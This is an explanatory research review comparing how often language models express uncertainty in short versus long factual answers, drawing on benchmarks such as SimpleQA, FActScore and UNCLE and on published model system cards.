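# Do language models say "I don't know" in long-form answers as reliably as in short ones?

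## What counts as saying "I don't know" in a short answer and in a long one?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text piece by piece, using patterns learned from an enormous body of writing. Many people now use them as reference works, but the models also present false statements as fact, in the same fluent tone as true ones. Researchers call these false statements hallucinations. One remedy is for the model to admit that it does not know. Most research on this remedy has used questions with short answers, as *LoGU* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out, but people often want a page of text.

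A user might ask a language model about a minor painter of the late nineteenth century who has a brief encyclopedia entry and little else in print about her. "When was she born?" is a short-form question because it asks for one fact and can be answered in a few words. "Write her biography" calls for a long-form answer, a passage of a paragraph or more that states many facts about her, probably including her date of birth. If the model doesn't know that date, its options for responding differ between the two cases.

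### What a model can do with a fact it lacks

The model can answer the short question with the right year, answer with a wrong one, or decline to answer. A reply that leaves out the year counts as declining, because the user asked for nothing else.

The model can handle the missing date in the biography in four ways. It can assert a year ("She was born in 1868"), which will usually be a hallucination if it has no information about the date. It can hedge by marking the date as uncertain or saying that it doesn't know it. It can omit the date and go straight to her training in Paris. Or it can refuse the whole request because it knows too little about her, and then the user also loses her nationality and profession, which the model may have had right. Readers can learn that the model lacks knowledge only from a hedge or a refusal. They can't tell whether it omitted the date because it didn't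 know it or to keep the answer short, though they may still prefer an omission to a page of caveats.

One biography can mix all of these except refusal, and the categories overlap. For example, "Born in the second half of the nineteenth century" asserts a half-century but omits the year. Hedges also vary in usefulness. Yang and colleagues distinguish between a model saying it does not know someone's birthday and a model saying, more vaguely, that it is unsure about the person's early life. They exclude vague hedges when they count accurate ones.

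A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would never pass off a guess as a fact, and nobody would have any use for it. So "as reliably" has to cover two things: whether the model admits ignorance when it lacks the fact, and whether it states the fact without needless doubt when it has it. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) put this into a formula for models that either answer or decline. Its prudence score is the share of questions beyond the model's knowledge that the model declines. Its over-conservativeness score is the share of questions the model could have answered correctly that it declines anyway. The two combine as

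$$\text{honesty} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(\text{prudence} + (1 - \text{over-conservativeness})\bigr).$$

A model ends up with one half if it always declines, which scores 1 on both parts, or if it never declines, which scores 0 on both. To score higher, a model has to tell the questions apart.

In a long answer, both failures can occur many times, since each claim can have either one. *LoGU* calls them uncertainty suppression, where the model doesn't express doubt when it should, and uncertainty misalignment, where it expresses doubt about things it could have answered correctly.

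### Scoring a short answer

The usual scheme for grading answers to short questions comes from SimpleQA, a test that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI released in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). Each of its 4,326 questions has a single answer that should not change over time. A language model compares each response with the reference answer and assigns one of three grades. A response is "correct" if it contains the full reference answer and nothing that contradicts it, "incorrect" if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, and "not attempted" if it neither gives the full reference answer nor contradicts it. If the painter's encyclopedia entry gives 1871, then "1871" is correct, "1868" is incorrect, and both "I don't know" and advice to look it up online count as not attempted.

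Under this definition, a hedged guess gets the same grade as a confident one. If the correct answer is 1871, "Probably 1871" counts as correct, while "Probably 1868, but I'm not certain" counts as incorrect because the definition includes wrong answers even when they are hedged. The grade reflects the model's doubt only if the model gives no guess.

Later tests have kept the scheme and adjusted the details. Under the grading instructions in *Cortex* (2026), an answer also counts as not attempted if it is too vague to make a factual claim. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) adds a label for cases where the grader cannot decide, and reports the share of not-attempted answers as a "hedging rate". The name can mislead, because the rate counts cases where the model declines to answer, not answers with caveats.

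Wei and colleagues compute two percentages from the three grades: the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If a model gets 30 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 50, these are 30% and 60%. Their harmonic mean, called the F-score, is 40%. Wei and colleagues concede that the F-score can still reward guessing, and describe an alternative that gives one point for a correct answer, zero for declining, and a penalty of *p* points for a wrong answer. With *p* set at 9, a model scores above zero only if more than 90% of its attempts are right.

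None of this measures how sure the model was. Researchers study that through calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and the share of its claims that are correct. Wei and colleagues measured it in two ways. First, they asked models to give a percentage confidence with each answer. If a model is perfectly calibrated, three quarters of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are right. Second, they asked a model the same question 100 times and counted how often its most frequent answer came up. In a well-calibrated model, answers that come up 60 times out of 100 should be right about 60% of the time. When asked for a percentage, the OpenAI models they tested in 2024 consistently overstated their confidence, though the answers they gave with higher confidence were more often right.

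Good calibration does not determine when a model should say "I don't know". A model that is 40% sure of the painter's birth year, and is right on 40% of such questions, is perfectly calibrated. Whether it should give the year or decline depends on how much harm a wrong year would do.

### Scoring a long answer

A biography has no single reference answer, and it usually mixes true and false claims, sometimes within one sentence. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) therefore splits the text into atomic claims, each carrying one piece of information. "She was born in Bergen in 1868 and studied in Paris" contains three: her birthplace, her birth year and where she studied. If the reference encyclopedia supports Bergen and Paris but not the year, the sentence scores two thirds.

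Min and colleagues chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages and gave each model the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by the name. Human annotators split each biography into claims, starting from a draft split by a language model, and other annotators checked the claims against Wikipedia. The three systems they first tested produced between 26 and 41 claims per biography on average. For a response *y* the score is

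$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of supported claims in } y}{\text{number of claims in } y},$$

and a model's FActScore is the average of *f* over all the prompts to which it responds. Checking by hand cost about four dollars per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, in which a program retrieves Wikipedia passages and a language model judges each claim against them.

Jerry Wei and colleagues extended the approach from biographies to 38 topics in LongFact (2024), with a checker called SAFE that looks up each claim through Google Search. They also added a measure of completeness, because a model can get a perfect FActScore by writing a single true sentence. The revised score sets a target number *K* of supported claims. Precision is the share of claims that the evidence supports, as in FActScore. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by *K*, capped at 1, and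 the final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) kept that formula in *VERISCORE* but objected that FActScore and SAFE extract everything in a text, including opinions and figures of speech that no source could confirm. Their method extracts only claims that someone could verify. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses it as the primary measure of long answers, with GPT-5 extracting and checking the claims.

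This procedure mostly leaves out hedges. A checker compares statements about the world with sources, but "I am not sure when she was born" is a statement about the model, which no encyclopedia can confirm or refute. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, told their human annotators that a sentence about the model's inability to answer contains no verifiable claim. The extraction rules in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) also exclude "lack-of-information statements", along with unattributed speculation.

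Sometimes a hedge is counted as an unsupported claim, which is worse than being ignored. In a biography of Zamfir Arbore that Min and colleagues examined, the search-based system PerplexityAI wrote that his life was poorly documented and that little information about him was available. That remark was counted as an unsupported claim. How often this happens must depend on the claim extractor. When Metropolitansky and Larson ran several extractors on the same answers from Microsoft's Copilot, SAFE's method found a claim in 98.7% of sentences and VeriScore's in 40.4%.

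| Treatment of the birth date | What the reader sees | Usual effect on an atomic-claim score |
|---|---|---|
| Assert | "She was born in 1868." | One more claim, supported or unsupported |
| Hedge | "I am not sure when she was born." | No claim; occasionally an unsupported one |
| Omit | Nothing about her birth | No claim |
| Refuse | "I don't know enough about her to write this." | FActScore leaves the response out of the average |

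Suppose the painter's biography contains ten claims, seven of them supported. Its precision is 70%. If the model turns the three false claims into honest hedges or silently deletes them, precision rises to 100% either way. Adding recall does not separate the two cases, since both versions score about 82% with *K* at 10. A high score is therefore evidence that a model asserts few falsehoods, but it doesn't show whether the model told the reader what it did not know. According to *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that asks for the same facts in short and long answers, no previous study in this line of work had specifically examined whether long answers contain hedges or whether those hedges are accurate.

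### Deciding what a model knows

To judge a hedge, researchers need to know whether the model had the fact. They cannot look this up inside the model as they would in a database, so they ask it the direct question, many times. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, worked out a version that later studies adapted. They put each question to PaLM 2-S, a Google model, behind ten different sets of sample questions and answers. Each time they took one "greedy" answer, built from the most probable next word at every step, and 16 answers with some randomness mixed in. They then sorted the facts into four grades:

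- HighlyKnown: every greedy answer is right. Asked who founded Science of Mind, the model always gave Ernest Holmes.
- MaybeKnown: some greedy answers are right. For the capital of Toledo District it gave Punta Gorda, the correct answer, on some occasions and Belmopan on others.
- WeaklyKnown: no greedy answer is right, but some of the random ones are. The model called the journalist Scott McGrew a film director, an actor and a musician before it hit on his real job.
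- Unknown: no answer is ever right. It placed Benedict, which is in Hubbard County, in Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas.

Tests of long answers tend to use a simpler check of what the model knows. *UNCLE* asks the short question five times and treats a fact as known if a single answer is right. *LoGU* relies on whether the model can answer the short question directly. A lucky guess can pass for knowledge in such checks. If a model guessed the painter's birth year from a range of forty plausible years, it would be right at least once in five attempts about 12% of the time, and at least once in 160 attempts about 98% of the time. Asking more times lowers the risk of missing something the model knows but raises the risk of counting a guess as knowledge.

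The more serious weakness is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Suppose an old auction catalogue misprinted the painter's birth year as 1868 and dozens of websites copied it. A model trained on those sites may answer "1868" on every attempt. A test that checks against a reference answer will label the fact unknown, which is fair, but the repeated answers show no sign of doubt, and the model may have nothing to prompt an "I don't know". The label "unknown" therefore covers both consistent errors and scattered guesses, and it is much more reasonable to expect a hedge on the guesses.

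Methods that work without a reference answer are more exposed to this problem. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) broke GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and put those questions to GPT-4 again. They treated a claim as suspect if the new answers differed in meaning. They state that this catches arbitrary errors but does not help when a model has learned a mistake from its training data. The method would therefore not flag the painter's 1868.

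Such errors also appear to persist in larger models. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine Qwen and Llama models on trivia and science questions and collected wrong answers that kept the same meaning across 15 further attempts. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but the number of these consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. On four models studied more closely, the semantic-entropy method detected consistent errors about as well as chance, or worse. Consistent errors tended to be specific to one model, so asking a second model can help. Llama3.1-70B made the same consistent error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B got consistently wrong.

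Repeated questioning can also miss knowledge that a model has. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers per question from three small open models and trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity to rank candidate answers. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Any test of the kind that *UNCLE* or *LoGU* uses would count those facts as unknown and a hedge on one of them as accurate.

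## Asked for the same facts both ways, when does a model admit ignorance more often?

Most models admit ignorance slightly more often in short answers than in long ones, but they rarely admit it in either. The main evidence comes from UNCLE, a benchmark in which Yang and colleagues ask for the same facts in both formats. They tested ten models from 2023 and 2024 and told each one to say when it was unsure. In either format, no model flagged more than 6% of the facts it did not know.

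### How UNCLE pairs its questions

Earlier tests of long answers mostly used open requests, such as asking for someone's biography. Yang and colleagues argue that these make it hard to compare how models hedge, because each model's answer can cover different facts. If two models introduce *The Godfather*, one may write about the plot and the other about the awards, and either may hedge on something trivial. UNCLE's long requests therefore list the facts the answer must cover.

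The facts come from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a property and a value. Yang and colleagues took 1,066 subjects from it: 319 people, 264 companies, 236 films, 171 astronomical objects and 76 diseases. The number of recorded properties varies by subject and roughly indicates how much people have written about it online. For each type of subject, the researchers kept the most common properties and removed unsuitable ones, such as database ID numbers. OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote the questions. The benchmark has about 4,000 long requests and more than 20,000 short questions.

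One long request is for a paragraph about the film *V for Vendetta* that gives its running time, original language, production designer, producer, distribution format and awards. Six short questions cover the same items one at a time.

Each model goes through three steps:

1. It answers each short question five times, with some randomness in its output, which sorts the facts into known (at least one right answer) and unknown.
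2. It then answers each short question once more and writes each long paragraph once, with the randomness turned off. The long prompt ends "You should express uncertainty for any aspect you are unsure about", and the short prompt has almost the same sentence.
3. GPT-4o compares each answer with the Wikidata value and labels each fact correct, incorrect or uncertain.

Two grading rules affect the results. Unlike SimpleQA's grader, GPT-4o labels any hedged answer uncertain, even if the answer includes a guess. It also marks a listed fact incorrect if a long answer never mentions it, so the incorrect count includes omissions as well as false statements.

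### The five measures

Let *K* be the number of facts the model knows and *U* the number it doesn't. The subscripts *c*, *w* and *h* stand for facts that the answer states correctly, gets wrong and hedges. Two of the measures show how the model treats each kind of fact:

$$\text{known-to-correct rate} = \frac{K_c}{K} \qquad\qquad \text{unknown-to-uncertain rate} = \frac{U_h}{U}$$

The unknown-to-uncertain rate is the measure most relevant to this section's question. It is similar to the prudence score in *Alignment for Honesty*, but it applies to single facts rather than whole questions.

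Uncertain accuracy is the share of hedges that fall on unknown facts:

$$\text{uncertain accuracy} = \frac{U_h}{K_h + U_h}$$

If a model hedged at random, its uncertain accuracy would roughly equal the share of facts it doesn't know. A score of 40% is therefore poor for a model that doesn't know 40% of the facts but respectable for one that doesn't know 15%.

The last two measures cover the answer as a whole:

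$$\text{factual accuracy} = \frac{K_c + U_c}{K_c + U_c + K_w + U_w} \qquad\qquad \text{expression accuracy} = \frac{K_c + U_h}{K + U}$$

Factual accuracy is the share of unhedged facts that are right. Expression accuracy counts both the known facts a model states and the unknown ones it hedges. It mostly reflects how much a model knows, because a model that never hedges still gets credit for every known fact it states. On short questions, GPT-4 scores 81.1% and Qwen2-7B 43.1%, although Qwen2-7B flagged a slightly larger share of its unknown facts.

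### What the ten models did

All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Unknown-to-uncertain, short | Unknown-to-uncertain, long | Uncertain accuracy, short | Uncertain accuracy, long | Known-to-correct, short | Known-to-correct, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 2.08 | 2.63 | 32.3 | 97.4 | 87.9 |
| GPT-4 | 3.11 | 6.00 | 4.82 | 13.8 | 95.1 | 87.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.76 | 0.97 | 3.08 | 8.25 | 97.4 | 96.1 |
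| DeepSeek-Chat | 2.90 | 0.83 | 7.45 | 29.2 | 95.5 | 94.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.42 | 1.12 | 42.3 | 41.2 | 89.2 | 81.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.86 | 0.79 | 25.0 | 40.0 | 92.5 | 85.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.47 | 2.16 | 25.9 | 46.7 | 89.7 | 78.9 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 5.41 | 1.87 | 22.3 | 37.2 | 92.6 | 83.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 4.05 | 4.00 | 31.2 | 57.8 | 85.5 | 79.9 |
| Qwen2-72B | 4.75 | 2.78 | 22.8 | 44.3 | 92.2 | 84.7 |

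Eight of the ten models flagged a larger share of their unknown facts in short answers than in long ones. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mixtral-8x7B and DeepSeek-Chat, the short rate was about three times the long one. For Qwen2-7B, also among the eight, the difference was only 0.05 percentage points, which is effectively a tie. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 flagged a larger share in long answers, and GPT-4's long-answer rate of 6.00% is the highest rate in the table. Yang and colleagues don't explain why OpenAI's two models differ from the rest. Eight out of ten isn't overwhelming evidence, since a fair coin gives eight or more heads in ten tosses about 5% of the time.

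Uncertain accuracy was higher in long answers for nine of the ten models and about the same in both formats for the tenth, Llama-3-8B. So models usually hedged less in long answers, but a larger share of those hedges were on facts they didn't know.

Qwen2-7B shows how both can be true. Its scores imply that, out of every 1,000 facts, it hedged on about 68 in short answers and 35 in long ones. About 21 of the short-answer hedges and 20 of the long-answer hedges were on unknown facts. So nearly all the extra hedges in short answers were on facts it had got right at least once in the five attempts. By the same calculation, the other five open models (those whose weights anyone can download) hedged two to five times as often in short answers as in long ones.

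I would be careful about calling the long-answer hedges "better aimed", though, because that depends heavily on what counts as known. A fact that a model gets right on only 20% of attempts still has about a 67% chance of counting as known. Hedging on such a fact is sensible, but it lowers uncertain accuracy if the fact counts as known. This may be why most models' short-answer hedges did worse than random hedging would have. Qwen2-7B lacked about half the facts, yet only 31.2% of its short-answer hedges were about those facts. The finer grades that Gekhman and colleagues use, such as MaybeKnown, would show whether the other hedges were about half-known facts.

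All ten models got a smaller share of their known facts right in long answers, with drops ranging from 1 percentage point for DeepSeek-Chat to almost 11 for Mistral-7B. Some of the drop comes from the study's design, which counts leaving out a listed fact as an error and uses the short question itself to test whether a model knows a fact. That test favors the short format, because a fact that a model can recall only while writing a paragraph would count as unknown.

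### A thousand facts put to Llama-3-8B

Percentages of percentages are hard to picture, so it helps to turn them into counts. Yang and colleagues don't give the share of facts that each model knew, but their other figures imply it. Expression accuracy is an average of the known-to-correct rate and the unknown-to-uncertain rate, weighted by the shares of known and unknown facts. If *k* is the known share, then for Llama-3-8B's long answers

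$$k = \frac{50.7 - 1.12}{81.6 - 1.12} \approx 0.616.$$

The short-answer figures give 0.615, which is reassuring, since the same five attempts decided what counted as known in both formats. Out of 1,000 facts, then, Llama-3-8B knew about 616 and didn't know about 384. The remaining measures fill in the other counts, rounded here to whole facts:

| What the answer did | Known facts, short | Known facts, long | Unknown facts, short | Unknown facts, long |
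|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated it correctly | 549 | 503 | 70 | 71 |
| Got it wrong (or, in a long answer, left it out) | 54 | 107 | 305 | 308 |
| Hedged | 13 | 6 | 9 | 4 |

The model flagged 9 of its 384 unknown facts in short answers and 4 in long ones. The short-answer rate is more than twice as high, but the difference is only five facts in a thousand. In both formats the model got about 300 unknown facts wrong without warning, despite the instruction to express uncertainty. A user who switched from long requests to short questions would gain very little from the extra hedges, and more from the 46 additional known facts that the short answers got right.

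Llama-3-8B gave the right answer for about 70 of the "unknown" facts, after failing on all five earlier attempts. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, and others were probably facts the model partly knew but had missed in those attempts. Either way, if the model had hedged on every fact in the unknown group, the reader would have lost some correct answers.

### How far to trust the figures

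UNCLE's biggest limitation is that its long-form requests list the facts to include, which is also what makes the comparison possible. If someone simply asks for a biography of the minor painter, a model that doesn't know her birth date can leave it out. UNCLE can therefore show how often a model hedges facts it was told to include, but it provides little evidence of how often models leave facts out in ordinary writing. Ordinary users also rarely add a sentence asking for uncertainty. I expect models to hedge less without one, though UNCLE doesn't test this.

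Wikidata can be incomplete as an answer key. It lists only video on demand as the distribution format for *V for Vendetta*, but the film also came out on DVD. A model that answered "DVD" would be correct, but GPT-4o could mark it wrong. If that happened five times, the fact would count as unknown, and the model would lose credit for not doubting a correct answer.

GPT-4o's grading is another source of uncertainty. Two annotators checked 100 samples and found errors in 5% of the long-answer labels and 3% of the short-answer ones, which is as large as most of the unknown-to-uncertain rates in the table. Most of the mistakes involved partly correct answers and long numbers, which shouldn't affect whether an answer counts as a hedge. But Llama-3-8B hedged only about 1% of the facts in its long answers, so even 100 of its paragraphs would contain only about five hedges, too few to establish how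 well GPT-4o recognises them.

Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, object to model judges more generally, and UNCLE is among the benchmarks they cite. They warn that labeling errors can badly distort measures of uncertainty. They instead use tasks such as matrix multiplication, where a long answer has exactly one correct form and a program can check every element. These tasks need no model judge, but they leave out most of what UNCLE tests, because a matrix contains no hedges and computing it doesn't require recalling facts such as birth dates. UNCLE's judge at least has a reference answer for every fact, so its task is easier than if it had to find the evidence itself.

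More worryingly, some of the results contradict each other. By the calculation used for Llama-3-8B, GPT-4 knew about 848 facts in 1,000 and hedged about 5 of the other 152 in its short answers. If those 5 made up 4.82% of its hedges, it must have hedged nearly 100 facts in all, about 94 of them known. But it answered 95.1% of its known facts correctly, so it could have hedged at most about 42 of them. The short-answer figures for GPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-Chat contain the same contradiction.

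Claude's results are also inconsistent about how much it knew. Its long-answer figures imply that it knew 75% of the facts and its short-answer figures imply 87%, although the test of knowledge was the same. DeepSeek-Chat has a smaller mismatch, 74% against 80%. Perhaps some of the published rates are averages over questions or domains, which could explain the mismatches. The six open models' results pass these checks, apart from a difference of about one percentage point in Qwen2-7B's known share. All six also flagged more of their unknown facts in short answers, if Qwen2-7B's tiny margin counts. I put more weight on these six models than on Claude's threefold difference or the two OpenAI exceptions.

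Yang and colleagues contradict themselves about which models hedge more often and which hedge more accurately. In their introduction, they describe closed models as hedging more often and open models as hedging more accurately. In discussing the results, they first agree that open models score better on uncertain accuracy, but then write that open models hedge more often and less accurately than closed ones. In the table, open models are more accurate. Their uncertain accuracy in long answers runs from 37% to 58%, compared with 8% to 32% for closed models, and they also lead in short answers. It is harder to tell which group hedges more often, because the closed models' short-answer figures don't add up.

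The charts that compare the two formats fact by fact are also too inconsistent to rely on. They sort facts by whether the model hedged in the short answer, the long answer, both or neither. In one of them, Mistral-7B hedges 14.5% of facts in short answers, while the table implies 5.6%. For Llama-3-8B, 8.2% of facts get a hedge in at least one format, but the table implies a maximum of little more than 3%. The caption defines "U-C" as uncertain in the short answer and certain in the long one, but the discussion uses it to mean the opposite. The caption is probably right, because its definition fits the table, where untrained models hedge more in short answers.

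These figures come from the May 2025 version of the study. Yang and colleagues published a later version, with a slightly different title, at EMNLP, a computational linguistics conference, in November 2025. Its abstract describes a benchmark of more than 1,000 subjects and no longer gives the number of questions. The later version still concludes that current models fail to convey uncertainty appropriately in long answers. The study also tests prompting and training as remedies, and training helps more.

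### Later tests

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of UNCLE on models from 2026. The closest later test uses questions about images. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) asked 218 of these questions to 12 open multimodal models from the InternVL and Qwen-VL families, ranging from 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. One version of each prompt asked for only the final answer, and the other asked for a detailed and thorough one. To measure abstention, the researchers told the models to return "unknown" if they couldn't answer confidently.

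On average, the models abstained on 16.8% of the questions in the short format and 3.3% in the long one. They did not know more in the long format, where accuracy was 54.6%, compared with 55.4% in the short one. In the best case, if every abstention replaced a wrong answer, abstaining prevented 38% of the errors in the short format and 7% in the long one. That gap is in the same direction as most of UNCLE's, but much bigger.

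Abstention also predicted errors much less well in long answers. Seifi and colleagues measure this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer shows more doubt than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. It was 0.66 for short answers and 0.53 for long ones, which they describe as a drop to chance (0.5). But most of that drop occurred because abstention was so rare. With 3.3% abstentions and about 45% wrong answers, the score couldn't have gone above roughly 0.54 even if every abstention had been justified. So the result doesn't contradict UNCLE's finding that the few hedges in long answers can be reasonably well placed.

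Seifi and colleagues suggest that one "unknown" works well when a question turns on a single fact, whereas a long answer spreads doubt over many claims. I don't find this fully convincing for their paired test, because both versions ask the same question and "unknown" would answer either. A simpler possibility is that an instruction to be detailed and thorough discourages a one-word reply. Their counting method may also exaggerate the gap, because they looked for the word "unknown" and would miss a long answer that said in other words that the picture was too blurred to tell. They also counted abstentions on whole questions, which are closer to refusals than to UNCLE's hedges on single facts.

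Newer evidence is available for short answers only. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, at the end of May 2026. They asked for accurate and concise answers and did not mention uncertainty. The models declined to answer fewer than 2% of the clear questions. Human raters found a hedge such as "I think" or "might" in 22.3% of the wrong answers and 8.2% of the right ones.

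That is more hedging than UNCLE's figures suggest, and the models did it without being prompted to. But Sadi and colleagues count hedges on wrong answers, while UNCLE counts them on facts that the model failed five times to give, and some of the newer study's questions are about common misconceptions. Sadi and colleagues also removed a key detail from each question, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became a question about "this chief". The models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time and answered the rest, although they had to guess what the question was about. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to these questions, not reliably more than the 22.3% for clear questions. Sadi and colleagues did not ask for the same facts in long answers, so it is still untested whether these models would hedge even this much in a page of text.

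## What do published tests of recent commercial models show about each format?

OpenAI's newer models make fewer false claims in long answers than its older ones, and commercial models vary greatly in how often they decline to answer short questions. The published results don't show whether these models still admit ignorance less often in long answers. OpenAI's reports on GPT-5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra include no hallucination test that asks for the same facts in both formats. Anthropic and Google don't seem to have published one either, though that is less certain.

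### GPT-5 in both formats

Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a document that reports how they tested it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) has results for both formats. The short questions come from SimpleQA. The long answers are biographies written from FActScore's prompts and responses to the two parts of LongFact. One part covers specific things such as people and places ("objects"), and the other covers broad concepts.

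All figures in the table are percentages, measured with web search off. OpenAI reports the shares of right and wrong answers to the short questions, and the "declined" column is the remainder. The long-answer columns show the share of claims that were false.

| Model | Short: right | Short: wrong | Short: declined | LongFact concepts: false | LongFact objects: false | Biographies: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
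| gpt-5-thinking | 55 | 40 | 5 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11 | 31 | 58 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 46 | 47 | 7 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 6.9 |
| o3 (older) | 54 | 46 | 0 | 5.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |
| o4-mini (older) | 24 | 75 | 1 | 2.3 | 9.6 | 37.7 |
| GPT-4o (older) | 44 | 52 | 4 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 5.6 |

On short questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini got a similar share right to o4-mini, the model it replaced, but it declined 52% of them, compared with 1% for o4-mini. Its rate of false claims in biographies was also lower, at 3.7% compared with 37.7%. However, models that decline more short questions do not always make fewer errors in long answers. GPT-4o declined only 4% of the short questions, but its biographies had a lower error rate than those of gpt-5-thinking-nano, which declined 58%.

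The biography results also don't show what gpt-5-thinking-mini did when it lacked a fact. It got only 22% of the short questions right, yet about 96% of its biographical claims were true. Perhaps its training data covered the people in FActScore well, since they all have Wikipedia pages, or it may have omitted or hedged claims where it lacked the facts. OpenAI had o3 list the factual claims in each answer and check them online, marking each one true, false or unsure. An "unsure" mark reflects o3's uncertainty about a claim, not hedging in the answer, which o3 probably left off the list.

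OpenAI reports in the same card that, with web search on, the share of false claims in biographies fell to 1.0% for both gpt-5-thinking and its mini version, and to 5.7% for o3. The search-off results are more relevant here because a model that can look up a birth date has less need to admit that it doesn't know it.

OpenAI also tested the models with search on, using prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The results give a slight clue about omission, because OpenAI reports the number of correct claims per answer as well as the error rate. For gpt-5-thinking, 4.5% of claims were wrong and the average answer had 7.2 correct ones. For o3, the figures were 12.7% and 7.7. That is roughly 0.3 wrong claims per answer for gpt-5-thinking and 1.1 for o3. So gpt-5-thinking made about 1.3 fewer claims per answer, and more than half of the difference was in wrong claims. It may be better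 than o3 at leaving out or hedging what it doesn't know, or it may have known more and written less.

The automatic grader adds some uncertainty, since human reviewers agreed with it on only 75% of claims. But when OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the humans did.

### OpenAI's later system cards

Results from different system cards are hard to combine into a trend. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) introduced GPT-5.2 in December 2025. According to the website Aigazine, OpenAI found that 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect on prompts resembling ChatGPT conversations, compared with 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking. In August, however, OpenAI had reported an error rate of 4.5% for GPT-5 Thinking on such prompts. The share of GPT-5 Thinking's answers with at least one major error instead rose, from 4.8% in August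 to 7.3% in December. Differences this large suggest that the prompts, the grading or the settings had changed, so the December figures can't be treated as a continuation of the August ones.

By 2026, OpenAI was using a different kind of test, for GPT-5.6 and then in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The test used conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, and measured how often the new model made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5, and GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol. The same test is the only one listed under hallucinations in the contents lists of two October 2026 documents, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

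This test uses realistic requests, but it counts a response as a success whether the model corrects the flagged error, hedges it or doesn't mention it. The selection may also favor newer models, because the test includes only conversations in which an earlier model made an error. OpenAI warns that the error rates will be much higher than in ordinary use.

One result in the GPT-5.6 card is closer to the question. OpenAI took earlier parts of real ChatGPT conversations, had GPT-5.6 Sol write the next reply, and used another model to check the replies for misbehavior. From this, OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would show 10% less "concealed uncertainty" than GPT-5.5. That reduction is small, and the evidence for it is weak. OpenAI used a lenient threshold for statistical significance and didn't correct for the number of behaviors it compared. When it checked the simulation against GPT-5.5's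 real conversations, the simulated rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra scored 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.2%, with lower scores being better. These probably aren't rates of factual error, because the benchmark appears among the alignment tests and the threefold difference matches OpenAI's statement that Astra is three times less likely to misrepresent its own capabilities. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI changed the scores to 2% and 9.4% around the launch and later changed them back. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card has "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items.

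### How often newer models decline short questions

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, got 60.1% right on a set of difficult short questions called 100Q-Hard and was unsure on 12.9%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card. If the rest were wrong, it got 27% wrong and admitted doubt on about a third of the questions it didn't get right. By the same calculation, gpt-5-thinking declined about a ninth of the SimpleQA questions it didn't get right, but the two question sets differ.

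Artificial Analysis runs an independent test, AA-Omniscience, which covers 42 economically relevant domains. Its main index adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for declining. Mythos Preview's reported score of 70.8% correct doesn't show how many of the remaining questions it got wrong and how many it declined. Its index would be about 42 if it got them all wrong and about 71 if it declined them all.

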